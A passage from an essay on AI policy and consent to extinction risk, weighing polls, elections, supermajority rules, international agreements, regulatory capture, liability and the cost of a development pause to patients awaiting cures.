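| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nobody yet; it asks a government to act | Everyone exposed | Not by itself |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | A court in California | Everyone exposed | Yes for new models from five companies; no for others |

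None of these would necessarily remove the risk from existing models, and people can keep using a model they have downloaded whatever a court or government does to its maker.

Collective decisions can also be too slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. VandeHei and Allen point out that 11 weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, there were no new laws, only a voluntary agreement the companies had signed at the White House. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, although the White House may resist.

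### What polls can show

Many Americans seem to want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These results are good evidence against the claim that the public has happily accepted the risk. But they don't show that the public has refused it, because nobody asked the respondents for permission or promised to act on their answers. People who think AI is moving too fast may disagree about whether to have a waiting period, a ban or just better testing. Someone can also be very concerned about a risk and still want to take it for the sake of new medicines.

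If the numbers were reversed and 64% of adults were content with the pace, they still could not consent for the other 36%. Surveys about medical trials have found that people approve of a study more readily than they accept being in it, so a poll on AI should ask what risk respondents would accept for themselves and their families.

Elections have more force than polls because the winners can pass laws. Stanton quotes an observer who thought voters in the November midterms had signaled that they were "unhappy about AI". But they were voting on other issues too, and we can infer little from a vote for a candidate about what risk of extinction the voter would accept.

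### Majorities, borders and regulatory capture

Suppose a legitimate parliament, after a well-informed debate, votes by 60% to 40% to allow a dangerous model. The 40% are exposed against their will. The majority also faces the danger of extinction, which gives it a reason to be careful, but the benefits may be shared unequally. An investor or a dying patient may accept a risk that a healthy young parent would refuse. Children, who bear the risk for longest, have no vote.

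One reply is to require more than a simple majority. A two-thirds rule would have blocked the model in this example without letting one person in a billion block it. This would work only if a failed vote stopped the company. American companies can now generally go ahead unless the government stops them, so a two-thirds rule for new laws would protect the companies. Van de Poel's other conditions also help, since people who lose a vote can still have a say in how to monitor the technology and when to stop it. But these protections only reduce the wrong to the minority and don't remove it.

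The problem is worse across borders. An AI built in California could kill a farmer in Kenya, who has no vote in American elections. If America blocks a model, the farmer benefits too, but only until a developer elsewhere builds one like it. Amodei gives this as a reason against a pause, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Defenders of a pause can answer that this is an argument for an international agreement. Amodei himself wants the United States to work with China on AI safety, and VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Countries would find it hard to agree. A 32-country Ipsos survey in 2026 found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Until they agree, a country can lower the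 risk to everyone by stopping its own companies, but any country that goes ahead exposes people to it who never had a say.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that the makers of many small custom models cannot afford the assessments and audits that large companies can. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather make companies liable for harm than require approval for their products. On this view, a company worried about its own models can slow down without asking for a law.

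The charge should be taken seriously, because an approving body controlled by the companies would be like an ethics committee made up of the trial's investigators. But it is a reason to keep companies from writing the rules, not to do without rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise thinks AI needs regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

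Lawmakers could also spare small companies by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models. Amodei's waiting period would do this, since it covers only frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones. Safety advocates would not exempt small models from every rule, because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

Liability works well to deter harms that a company can pay for. It is much weaker against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company many times over, and useless against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. It also doesn't give people the say beforehand that they lose when they cannot leave.

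### People who cannot leave a pause

A pause would also bind people who never agreed to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about the cures, a two-year pause could delay a cure until after the death of a patient it would have saved. She could not opt out of the pause, just as people who object to AI development cannot opt out of its risks.

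Supporters of a pause can reply that a pause, unlike extinction, can be reversed, but the delay would still do this patient irreversible harm.

A better reply is that withholding a possible benefit is usually less serious than imposing a danger. In a medical trial, leaving out someone who wanted to join is a smaller wrong than enrolling someone who refused. The patient has a strong claim to existing treatments, but a weaker claim that everyone else should risk their lives so that somebody can invent a new one. This reply does not settle the matter, because a government that halts promising research does more than fail to help, but it suggests that people who want to impose the risk of extinction need a stronger justification than people who want to delay.

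The size of the benefit matters too. Suppose a one-year pause would cause 20 million deaths by delaying new treatments (an invented figure). To prevent as many deaths on average, it would have to cut the chance of human extinction by 0.25 percentage points, since 0.25% of 8 billion people is 20 million. A useful pause could easily do that if the chance of extinction is anywhere near Amodei's 25%, but no pause could if the chance is one in a million. A pause might also increase the danger if it let a more reckless developer take the lead.

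Governments could also reduce the harm a pause does. They could halt only the training of more powerful general models and let researchers keep using existing ones to look for drugs. They could spend more on medical research during the pause, and set a date for a new vote so that the pause would not continue by default. The patient would still be bound by a decision she opposed, but she would lose less by it and would have another chance to change it.
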